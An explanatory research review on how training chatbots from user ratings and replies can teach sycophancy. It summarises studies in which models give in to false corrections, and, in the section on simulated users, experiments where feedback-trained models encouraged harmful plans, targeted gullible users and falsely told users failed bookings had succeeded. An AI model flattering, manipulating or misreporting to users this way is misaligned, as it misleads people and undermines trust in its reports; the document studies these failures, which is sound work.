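Users in this example remain equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones as the model improves. The number of mistaken disputes hardly changes, but justified disputes become rare because the model makes fewer errors. A rule of trusting users' corrections could therefore work well for one model and badly for its more accurate successor.

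The share of corrections that are mistaken depends on the ratio between the rates at which users dispute right and wrong answers. If users disputed only 1% of right answers, the shares would be 9%, 32% and 71%. If they still disputed 3% of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones, the shares would be 55%, 85% and 97%.

The rates may also change as models improve. A better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot. In *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering questions with a chatbot's help, users were much more likely to overcome a mistake by the small model Llama-3.1-8B than one by GPT-4o. But users could also trust better models more and so be less likely to dispute right answers. Accuracy also varies by topic. A model that is nearly always right about planets may often be wrong about a village's bus timetable, where a resident's correction is still good evidence.

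*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) comes closest to measuring these rates. It examined WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. The study used one language model to judge whether the assistant was correct and whether the user's next message pushed back.

| What the assistant did | Pushback when the assistant was correct | Pushback when it was incorrect |
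|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user's position | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Users' pushback depended more on whether the assistant agreed with them than on whether it was right. If the rates at which users challenged right and wrong answers held for all answers, 76% of challenges would be mistaken with an assistant that is right 80% of the time, and 94% with one that is right 95% of the time.

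Those figures are probably too pessimistic for chats in general. Huang selected users who had already taken a position, whereas many people ask a question because they have no answer in mind. The sample also left out users who ended the conversation, and a model's "incorrect" challenge could be an unwarranted refusal rather than a factual error. When a second language model judged a smaller set of challenges, users pushed back on 13.8% of the correct ones and 26.6% of the incorrect ones, a clearer difference. Even so, users are far less discerning in all these estimates than under the invented rates of 40% and 3%.

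### When models give in and when they fix mistakes

When a user pushes back, a model may abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one. Early experiments mostly found that pushback did harm. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) recounts that models reversed about 46% of their answers after a simple "are you sure?", and that their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

Newer models are less likely to give in. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, put 60 models through nine scripted conversations and found that more capable models gave in less often (a correlation of about −0.65). Only two of the scripts involved a false fact, such as 5 × 9 = 54. The other seven covered rash plans and improper requests, so the trend is not mainly about factual answers.

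A model that rarely changes its answers may also be resisting valid corrections. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores separately whether a model holds its position under pressure and whether it changes its view when given evidence. In one example, the user is a team lead who insists that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should not agree on that basis alone, but it should change its view if the user produces a message in which the colleague admits it.

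*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) counted how often four small open models corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones when challenged. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, was told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and replied before answering again. One model, Qwen3-4B, initially answered about 66% of a set of exam questions correctly. When its replies were limited to 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy barely changed. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. Tests that cut replies short can therefore make pushback look more harmful than it is.

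Lee derives a rule for when pushback helps. If a model repairs a share $c$ of its wrong answers and abandons a share $k$ of its right ones, pushback raises accuracy as long as the share of challenged answers that were right is below

$$\frac{c}{c+k}$$

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, reconsidering does more harm than good when more than 76% of disputes are mistaken. Lee challenged every answer, but real users choose what to dispute, so the share of mistaken disputes in deployment depends on how often users dispute right and wrong answers. With the invented rates of 40% for wrong answers and 3% for right ones, 23% of disputes would be mistaken at 80% accuracy and 59% at 95%, so reconsidering would help in both cases. At 99% accuracy, 88% would be mistaken, and reconsidering would do more harm than good unless the model also became better at telling mistaken disputes from correct ones.

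Lee's test is limited because the models had at most 8 billion weights and the user never proposed an alternative answer. It also found that an apology doesn't reliably show that a model has given up its answer. Another of the models, OLMo-2 7B, began 80% of its long replies by conceding to the user but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers.

How often a model adopts a specific wrong answer that a user pushes depends heavily on how hard the answer is to check. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight current models with their reasoning features turned off. After three scripted pushes, the models had adopted the user's answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts, which include the Venus question. They had adopted it in 48.0% of conversations about logic puzzles where refuting the answer meant combining 12 or 16 clues.

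Most of those failures came on problems the model could not reliably solve. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve the puzzle and 35.5% of the time when they couldn't. Two of the models, retested with maximum reasoning, did not give in on any puzzle or equation.

Models give in much more often when the user keeps arguing. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a mistaken user who never conceded and answered each reply with a new argument. Each conversation began with one of 100 questions that rested on a false assumption, such as the idea that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The table shows the share of conversations in which each model had endorsed the false claim by a given turn. It includes two to eight questions per model on which the model didn't state the correct position at the start.

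| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 53% | 58% | 65% |

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 5, which almost never gave in on the simple facts that Yang and colleagues used. The facts in SPINE are more obscure, and its simulated user adapts. When Tang and colleagues replaced that user with a fixed script, DeepSeek V4 Pro's capitulation rate at turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%. The two studies also count capitulations differently. SPINE stops at the first one, whereas Yang and colleagues leave out any that the model takes back before the end, which sometimes happens.

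The studies also seem to disagree about when models give in. Yang and colleagues found that 84% of lasting capitulations began at the first push, and concluded that a model that resists the first push usually resists the rest. But their conversations ended after three pushes, and most of GPT-5.6 Terra's capitulations in SPINE came after turn 5.

Exact capitulation rates deserve little weight because small changes in wording can change them substantially. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), replacing a standard script with 12 alternatives lowered the capitulation rates of three small models by 13 to 29 percentage points on average.

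When a model gives in to a false correction, its reasoning often still contains the right answer. Where Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning, the correct fact appeared in half of the cases where Claude Sonnet 5 gave in on factual questions, and in 83% of such cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that this pattern is the most common failure in models that reason well. A training example built only from the visible answer would leave that reasoning out.

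All these tests start with a blank conversation, without the notes from earlier chats that a memory feature adds. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of two weeks of real chats from 38 people, about 90 messages each. The researchers asked five models for personal advice, with and without context from these chats, and measured how often the advice was too agreeable. Adding a memory profile of the user raised the rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. The study did not test facts, so it is unclear whether a stored profile would also make a model quicker to accept a false claim, such as that Mercury is the hottest planet.

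### What persistent users add to the training data

Few people argue with a chatbot for 25 turns. Jain and colleagues note that WildChat conversations average 2.5 turns. But users who persist leave more objections in the data. Suppose 95 users each object once to a correct answer and five users object ten times each. Those five supply 50 of the 145 objections, or about a third. A pipeline that treats each objection as a separate example gives each of them ten times as much influence as each of the other users.

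Later objections may also be less reliable than first ones, because users who were right have no reason to continue once the model fixes its mistake, while users who were wrong may keep objecting as long as the model keeps its answer. As a rough illustration, the invented dispute rates imply that 23% of first objections are mistaken when the model is 80% accurate. Suppose Lee's measured rates for Qwen3-4B apply to every objection, so that the model corrects 43.2% of wrong answers and abandons 13.6% of right ones each time. If every dissatisfied user keeps objecting, the mistaken share rises to 31% of second objections, 41% of third and 51% of fourth. Real users often give up sooner, and no study has measured whether those who are right give up faster than those who are wrong.

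If the model gives in to a false correction, the log can make this look like a success. If a user objects to the correct answer, "Venus", four times and the model then agrees on "Mercury", the log contains four complaints about the correct answer and none about the false one. A developer who reads silence as satisfaction would count only "Mercury" as a good answer, and a thank-you from the user would strengthen that impression. The model's four correct replies would look like failed attempts, although a fact-checker would have rewarded them.

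When a model gives in to a false correction, several more wrong answers can follow in the log, because the false answer stays in the text that the model reads before each new reply. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in the conversation before asking models to solve a problem. Performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding, even for strong models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. It fell by at least a further 14% as the number of times the model's earlier mistake was repeated rose from one to five.

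## How do user ratings teach a model to agree with false claims?

A user who believes that Mercury is the hottest planet may click thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees and thumbs-down when it answers Venus. According to the analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), what happens when a developer trains on many such ratings depends on whether agreeing answers earn more reward than correcting ones, and on how often the model already agrees.

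### How training turns a reward gap into agreement

For a prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. The KL term is the penalty for leaving the reference model, and it is zero when the two models' answer probabilities are the same. The number $k$ is the optimisation strength. It corresponds to $1/\beta$ in the DPO loss, so a larger $k$ means that the reference model holds the new one back less.

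Shapira and colleagues study the ideal case, in which training finds the best possible solution for each prompt. That solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the reference model's average of $e^{kr}$, makes the probabilities sum to 1.

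Now suppose the prompt contains a false claim. Let $A$ be 1 for answers that agree with the claim and 0 for answers that correct it. The change in the chance of agreeing is

$$P^*(A=1)-P_{\text{ref}}(A=1)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(A,\;e^{k\,r}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The new chance of agreeing is the reference model's average of $A\,e^{kr}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old chance leaves the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which is the covariance of $A$ and $e^{kr}$, divided by $Z$. Agreement therefore grows exactly when agreeing answers have a larger average reward factor, $e^{kr}$, than correcting ones. When optimisation is weak, agreement grows if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones.

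The formula is easiest to apply when every agreeing answer earns the same reward and every correcting answer earns $\Delta$ less. If the reference model agrees with probability $p$, the trained model agrees with probability

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{k\Delta}}{1-p+p\,e^{k\Delta}}$$

In other words, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{k\Delta}$.

| Chance of agreeing before training | After, if $k\Delta=1$ | After, if $k\Delta=3$ | After, if $k\Delta=5$ |
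|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 23% | 69% | 94% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 2.0% | 13% |

When $k\Delta = 1$, a model that agreed 10% of the time before training agrees about 23% of the time afterward, while one that agreed 0.1% of the time agrees about 0.27% of the time. Both rates more than double, but the second model still corrects the user almost every time. Training reweights answers that the reference model already gives, and a model that almost never agrees has very few agreeing answers to reweight. This protects firmly held answers in a single round of training, but a later round would start from the higher rate.

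The protection weakens as the optimisation strength or the reward gap grows. Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference in reward between two answers into the probability that raters prefer one over the other. A gap of 1 means raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 0.4 means 60%. If $\beta$ is 0.1, then $k$ is 10, and a 60% preference multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 58, which would raise a 0.1% chance of agreeing to 5.5%. Real training usually stops well short of this ideal solution, so 5.5% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

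The protection also depends on how the model answers when it can see the user's claim, because $p$ is the chance that it agrees with that claim, not the chance that it makes the same mistake unprompted. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured how firmly 13 open models with 7 or 8 billion weights held their answers to plain multiple-choice questions, then had a user object. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the models that had gone through post-training (the fine-tuning and preference training that turn a raw language model into an assistant) gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

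Larger current models give in to false claims less often on simple facts. If training started from the rates in Yang and colleagues' tests, a $k\Delta$ of 1 would raise how often a model gives in from 1.3% to 3.5% on easily checked facts and from 48% to about 72% on hard logic puzzles. Training on approval should therefore do most of its damage on questions where a model is already unsure.

### Where the reward gap comes from

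The gap in reward between answers that agree with a false claim and answers that correct it comes only from comparisons where people choose between the two. Optimisation amplifies this gap but doesn't create it. Shapira and colleagues show that if the reward model fits people's preferences exactly, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons against corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers are polite and plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so servile that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning, which correspond to their reward relative to the correction, are slightly negative (−0.09) because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow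 wins. Weak optimisation would therefore reduce agreement.

Strong optimisation can also make a model agree less, even when agreement has the higher average reward. Suppose every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while corrections earn 0 nine times in ten and 5 the tenth time, when the explanation is excellent. Agreement then averages 1 and correction 0.5. If the model starts by agreeing 10% of the time, an optimisation strength of 0.1 raises this to 10.3%, but a strength of 1 lowers it to 1.9%, because stronger optimisation increasingly favours the excellent corrections, which have the highest reward. A developer who wants a model to keep correcting false claims therefore has a reason to collect excellent corrections as well as count how often raters dislike poor ones.

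Collecting more ratings reduces random error but not a bias that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* about paid raters working under the same stressful conditions, but they have not yet tested it. The same reasoning applies when many users share a misconception.

### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion weights and trained on human comparisons. They took questions from factual benchmarks and added a cue, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or an "Are you sure?" after the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate, and the reward models scored all 128.

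The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models, and slightly higher for "Are you sure?" than for gentler cues. The correcting answers scored higher on the remaining prompts, so training against these reward models would make the model more likely to agree on some questions and less likely to agree on others.

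The 30–40% figure could be too high or too low. The instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and a reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would appear to favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so favoring agreement there means favoring the truth. Commercial reward models are also often much larger than the ones they tested.

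The researchers then checked whether the measured gap predicts behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward, so a larger N means stronger optimisation. As N grew, the model agreed with users more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. This is good evidence that the gap predicts whether optimisation raises or lowers agreement, particularly because a different model had written the answers used to measure the gap. A related model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

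Unlike best-of-N, an experiment at Meta changed the model's weights. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights on rewards from an AI judge. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery. For each value, they wrote one set of grading rules that prized it and another that prized its opposite. They then counted how often each trained model endorsed claims that it should have challenged. The gap between the two groups was 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. This growth fits the prediction that more optimisation widens the effect. But the effect was modest even though the values were chosen to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values gave differences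 in both directions.

### Agreement without any reward for agreeing

A model can become more sycophantic even when its training data doesn't favour agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published the data from each training stage. When a user objected, the model abandoned 12% of its correct answers before DPO and 32% after.

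Only 11 examples in the preference data, 0.004% of the total, involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a false correction. Across the whole dataset, preferred answers agreed with users no more than rejected ones did. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues trace the change to the models that wrote the answers. In half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. A model trained on that half alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped so that the smaller model's answers were preferred. Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in predicted most of the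 variation in the trained model's rate. KTO, a method suited to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, passed on this tendency at least as strongly as DPO. Training the model only to imitate the preferred answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

This limits what Shapira and colleagues' analysis can explain, because it treats each prompt separately and so cannot describe how training on ordinary questions affects a model's behavior in disputes. It also means that a developer could remove every rating that rewards agreement and still train a more sycophantic model, if users prefer, for unrelated reasons such as better writing, the answers of a capable model that gives in to them.

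### When users rate answers to their own questions

Raters might reward agreement because it seems kind, even when they know the claim is false, or because they believe the claim themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. In the Venus chat, the user who raised the misconception about Mercury believes it, whereas an independent rater probably would not, or could look it up.

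In deployment data, the person rating an answer is nearly always the person who wrote the prompt, so the conjecture matters more for thumbs-up buttons than for paid annotation. No one seems to have tested it directly, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues' audit of three public preference datasets provides indirect evidence. They graded how agreeable each answer was and compared preferred answers with rejected ones. Positive numbers in the table mean that preferred answers were more often the more agreeable ones, or more often endorsed a claim that should have been challenged.

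| Dataset | Who chose the preferred answer | Agreeableness, all claims | Agreeableness, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | Wrongly endorsed a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public, on their own prompts | +8.6 | +23.4 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators, partly on their own prompts | +1.5 | −2.3 | +0.1 |

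The order in the first column of numbers fits the conjecture, as does the large figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena. But much of the overall preference for agreement is harmless, because many of the users' claims were true. Chatbot Arena users who made an invalid claim but sounded open to correction slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (−3.5 points).

The datasets also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of authorship. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, trained annotators in five countries chose among four answers, three of which a model had written to represent different values. The annotators began with a set prompt or one of their own, and wrote every later message themselves. So even the dataset with the smallest tilt toward agreement contains many ratings by people who wrote the messages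 being answered. When a message made an invalid factual claim, its American annotators more often preferred the more agreeable answer, by 10.1 points, based on only 375 comparisons.

A direct test would keep the prompts and answers fixed and change only the rater. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains judgments from three to five independent annotators on answers to real users' prompts, drawn from collections such as WildChat, but no ratings from the users who wrote the prompts. In Chatbot Arena, the users who write the prompts also vote on the answers. A researcher could ask independent annotators to judge Chatbot Arena's answer pairs, train one reward model on each set of votes, and compare the reward gaps on prompts that contain a false claim.

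### Simulated users who reward bad answers

In an early demonstration of the effects of training on ratings, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had one language model play the user and trained another, usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to please it (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). In each round, the simulated user scored thousands of conversations. The researchers counted the top sixteenth as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then used KTO to train the second model on those labels before the next round.

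The conversations covered four settings. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In the second, they asked whether to try something risky for the first time. In the third, they asked political questions that revealed their leanings. In the fourth, they asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed and the users could not see the error.

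Before training, the model behaved acceptably in most of these conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, and told users that failed bookings had gone through. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights showed the same pattern.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users gullible and hinted at this in a user description that the model could read. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The blog version of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* suggests that the number of exploitable conversations matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes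 up less than 5% of its training data. If so, a large chatbot could learn to flatter a small minority of its users, because even a small minority would include many people.

A deployed model may get similar information from a memory feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user made a doubtful claim. With the profile, the models wrongly endorsed claims more often, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

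Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by having GPT-4o-mini veto bad conversations before training. This often helped but did not solve the problem. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the therapy setting, the veto caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. The researchers think it extrapolated from milder conversations that passed the veto, in which users had rated slightly worse answers above slightly better ones. A filter that removed every answer of "Mercury" but kept evasive answers that pleased the same users might fail in a similar way.

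Mixing in standard safety data didn't help much either, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. But it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer could have thought the problem was gone.

The simulated users were much easier to please with bad answers than most real people are, and the researchers call the setting about risky first-time choices unrealistic. The experiments are better evidence of what this kind of training can produce than of how often it happens.

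### Does the effect reach neutral questions?

In all of this evidence, the model agrees in response to a cue, such as a stated claim, an objection or a sign of what the user wants to hear. None of it shows a model losing a correct answer to a neutral question. The false booking confirmations are a partial exception, since the user had claimed nothing false. But there the model misreported a tool's error message that was in its context, which is different from losing a correct belief about the world.

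We might expect ratings to teach a model to agree with false claims mainly when the prompt indicates what the user believes. Suppose 30% of people think that Mercury is the hottest planet. If everyone rates answers to the neutral question "Which planet is hottest?", 70% prefer "Venus", and the reward favours the correct answer. Prompts that include "I think it's Mercury" come only from the 30%, and if nine in ten of them prefer an answer that agrees, the reward on those prompts strongly favours agreement. A model that learned both patterns perfectly would answer "Mercury" to users who say they believe it and "Venus" to everyone else.

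Ratings could still erode a belief directly if most people share the misconception, or if those who share it rate more often. Suppose 1,000 people ask the neutral question, 300 of them hold the misconception, and the model tells them all "Venus". If 10% of the 300 click thumbs-down and 2% of the other 700 click thumbs-up, the correct answer gets 30 bad ratings and 14 good ones. These rates are invented, but they show how a correct answer can get mostly bad ratings even when most users believe it.

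An effect learned on prompts with cues could also spread to prompts without them, because the model uses the same weights for both. Blank and colleagues found that training on ordinary preference pairs changed how a model handled disputes, even though the data contained hardly any, which makes such spread plausible. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often carried over to others, but their most harmful models often scored about the same as before on standard sycophancy tests. When only 2% of users were gullible, there was no difference.

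Other findings suggest that models can keep answering neutral questions correctly while becoming more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues tested capitulation on 1,000 questions that every model in their study answered correctly before the objection, so the rise from 12% to 32% occurred even though the models still gave correct neutral answers. However, this selection would have excluded any questions that training had caused a model to get wrong. Yao and colleagues found that post-training made models hold their answers to plain questions more firmly but also give in more readily. Their result covers post-training as a whole rather than training on user ratings, and a model can hold a wrong answer firmly.

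Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. If users' ratings make a model warmer, it could also lose some factual accuracy. But Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth directly, so the size of any such effect from ratings is unknown.

Asking about the same claim from both sides can help show whether retraining made a model more sycophantic or eroded its belief. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) had users take opposite positions on a range of topics. On cats versus dogs, the model agreed with 100% of users on one side and 95% on the other, which is pure sycophancy. On the shape of the Earth, it agreed with every user on one side and none on the other. If retraining made a model more sycophantic about the hottest planet, the model would agree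 more often with users who say Mercury and still agree with those who say Venus. If its belief had eroded, it would also start to disagree with users who say Venus.

The most informative experiment would train a model only on prompts that include a user's opinion, then test it on prompts without one. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses this design with 1,000 true-or-false questions and measures accuracy with and without the opinion, but its training aims to reduce sycophancy. Running the same comparison on a model trained to maximise users' ratings would show how much of the damage, if any, reaches people who never mentioned the false claim.

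## How does training on users' replies put their claims into the model?

A thumbs-down shows only that a user disliked an answer, while a written reply can also contain the answer the user wanted. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model correctly answers "Canberra", and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." A developer could fine-tune the model on the transcript, have the model revise its first answer using the reply and train it on the revision, or use self-distillation, which trains the model to answer without the reply as it would with the reply in view. Any of these methods can teach the model to answer "Sydney", but the choice of method affects which questions elicit that answer and how strongly.

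### Fine-tuning on the transcript

The user's own words usually don't count in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, give the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning, which for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the context, $y_t$ is the answer's token number $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. The sum covers only the answer. The user's "Sydney" belongs to $x$, so training does not reward the model for predicting it, although it does affect what the model learns to say next.

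If the model gave in to the user's objection, the transcript contains two answers. Training on both makes "Canberra" more likely after the plain question and "Sydney" more likely after the objection, which teaches the model to capitulate but also reinforces the correct belief. Training on the last answer alone teaches only the capitulation. Replies from later in the chat are more likely to weaken the belief. If the user goes on to ask for a travel guide to the capital, the model may describe Sydney, and a developer who trains on that exchange without the earlier messages teaches the model a false answer to a neutral question.

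Some developers train on users' words, as Meta did in one BlenderBot experiment. The model then learns to predict "No, it's Sydney" as something a user would write. It is unclear how far such a claim spreads to the model's own answers, but training on false statements can change those answers. In one experiment in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), models trained on false capitals began their answers with the false city on 121 of 165 prompts. After 2,048 more updates on data that left out the affected countries, the number rose to 146. In related experiments, training on the corresponding true statements suppressed the false answers. Chat data labels the speaker of each message, which might weaken the effect.

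Fine-tuning on old transcripts also copies the weaknesses of the model that wrote the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on logged ChatGPT answers, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 58.1% to 51.2%. Some of the answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which does worse than Qwen3-4B on many of the benchmarks, so the drop is not evidence that users' claims lowered the score.

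### Rewriting the answer

Meta's rewriting method, reinforcement learning from human interaction, can teach the model to answer the original question with "Sydney", because it uses DPO to train the model to prefer the rewrite. In their published prompt for producing rewrites, Jin and colleagues tell the model to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, but they give no similar instruction about facts. They also tell it not to mention the feedback. A rewrite could therefore state that Sydney is Australia's capital without any sign that the claim came from a user.

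This error is more likely to pass the filters in a long answer than in a short one. The filters drop pairs whose original answer is short, so a one-line "Canberra" would probably never reach training, but a long guide to Australia that names Canberra could pass. They also drop pairs whose reward scores differ by more than 1, but changing one city's name in a long guide might barely alter the score. The rewrite would still need to score at least as high as the original.

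Most of the method's benefit came from filtering. Without it, training improved results by 2.5 points on an evaluation based on individual users' preferences and 3.3 points on standard benchmarks, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 points with filtering. Jin and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to vague prompts, harmful feedback and replies that contradicted earlier requests, but they do not report how many replies contained factual errors.

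They also trained a model on rewrites made without access to the old answer or the user's reply. It scored 34.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a baseline, while the model trained with replies scored 35.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, the scores were 50.0 without replies and 51.2 with them. The replies made a larger difference in the evaluation based on users' preferences, raising the win rate from 46.3% to 52.0%. Since using the replies barely changed the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores, those scores are unlikely to reveal that a few of the replies were false.

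During training, the prompt also includes the user's persona, so some of what the model learns may apply mainly to users with similar preferences. Jin and colleagues did not test whether a false claim learned from one user would also affect the model's answers to users with different preferences.

### How self-distillation works

In March 2026, Kleine Buening and colleagues published a self-distillation method that has no separate rewriting step. It splits each conversation into triples $(x, y, o)$, where $x$ is the conversation up to and including the user's prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, and $o$ is the user's next message. In the example, $x$ is the question about Australia, $y$ is "Canberra" and $o$ is "No, it's Sydney."

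The method first records $p_i$, the probability that the model gives token $i$ of the answer after reading $x$ and the answer's earlier tokens. It then adds $o$ to the prompt, with a note saying that this is a future user message and that the model should use it to guide its answer. With the reply in view, the same token has probability $q_i$. The training signal is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

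$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Training makes the token more likely given $x$ alone if the signal is positive, and less likely if it is negative. In one example, a user asked for a more formal version of an email, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received strongly negative signals.

The probabilities in the next table are invented, and in every row the user falsely insists on Sydney.

| Probability of "Canberra" before the reply | With the reply in view | Signal |
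|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| 0.98 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| 0.98 | 0.05 | −2.98 |

The question, the answer and the false claim are the same in both rows, but the signal is about 48 times as strong in the second because the model gives in more readily. The same rule applies to true corrections. If a model wrongly answered "Sydney" with probability 0.70 and a user's correction lowered that to 0.05, the signal on "Sydney" would be −2.64. Self-distillation therefore works best with a model that accepts true corrections and resists false ones.

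A second way to write the method shows where the lost probability goes. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<i})\;\|\;\bar\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,o,\,y_{<i})\big)$$

where each $\pi$ gives the probabilities of every possible next token, and the bar means that training treats the second set as a fixed target during each update. If "Canberra" falls to 0.60 with the reply in view and "Sydney" takes the other 0.40, each update pulls the answer to the plain question towards that 60–40 split. The method then recalculates the target using the updated model, so the target can move as well. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that a target that follows the model quickly can amplify noise, while a frozen one becomes outdated.

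Rewriting handles the same uncertainty more crudely. Suppose 1,000 users make the false correction, and the model produces 600 rewrites that name Canberra and 400 that name Sydney. In the 600 pairs, both answers name Canberra, so they teach the model nothing about the capital. The other 400 favour Sydney. Unless the filters remove them, DPO can raise the share of answers naming Sydney above 40%.

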